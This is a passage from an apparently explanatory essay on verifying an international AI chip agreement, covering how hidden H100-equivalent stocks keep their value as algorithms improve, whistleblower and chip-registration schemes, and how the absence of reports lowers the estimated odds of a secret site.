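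Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100e and loses 36 per cent of them in five years. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 50 per cent a year, it will be 7.6 times as high by then, and the remaining 64,000 H100e could train a model that would have taken about 490,000 at the start. The hidden stock would lose importance only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped. Anyone who expects old chips to become harmless is therefore also relying on the agreement's research restrictions, which may be harder to verify than the chips.

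A more promising approach is to ask people who know where the chips went. Scher and colleagues would interview technicians, hardware sellers and data-centre builders, and protect anyone who reported hidden chips. Investigators could start with the list of missing serial numbers, because each number can be traced to a first buyer. Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners who move their chips to monitored sites. This could help a great deal in China, where smuggling causes most of the error in the count. If owners could register smuggled chips without penalty, many might do so, and inspectors could replace a very uncertain estimate with a list of registered chips.

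Payments won't persuade a government that is deliberately hiding chips, but a secret programme needs staff, who might report it. If each of 200 people who knew about a site had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only ten people knew. Spreading the chips over many small sites would not remove this risk. Parshall estimates that 130 sites would need one or two full-time repair technicians, and says that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

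These chances are probably too high for a state programme, because a state can choose loyal staff and punish their families. Outside intelligence may matter more. According to Baker, it did in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear sites.

If nobody reports a hidden site, that is some evidence that none exists. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a hidden site, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody would reveal such a site within a year. The chance of a hidden site falls to 11 per cent after one year without a report, and to 6 per cent after two. The second year is weaker evidence if the people willing to talk would already have done so in the first.
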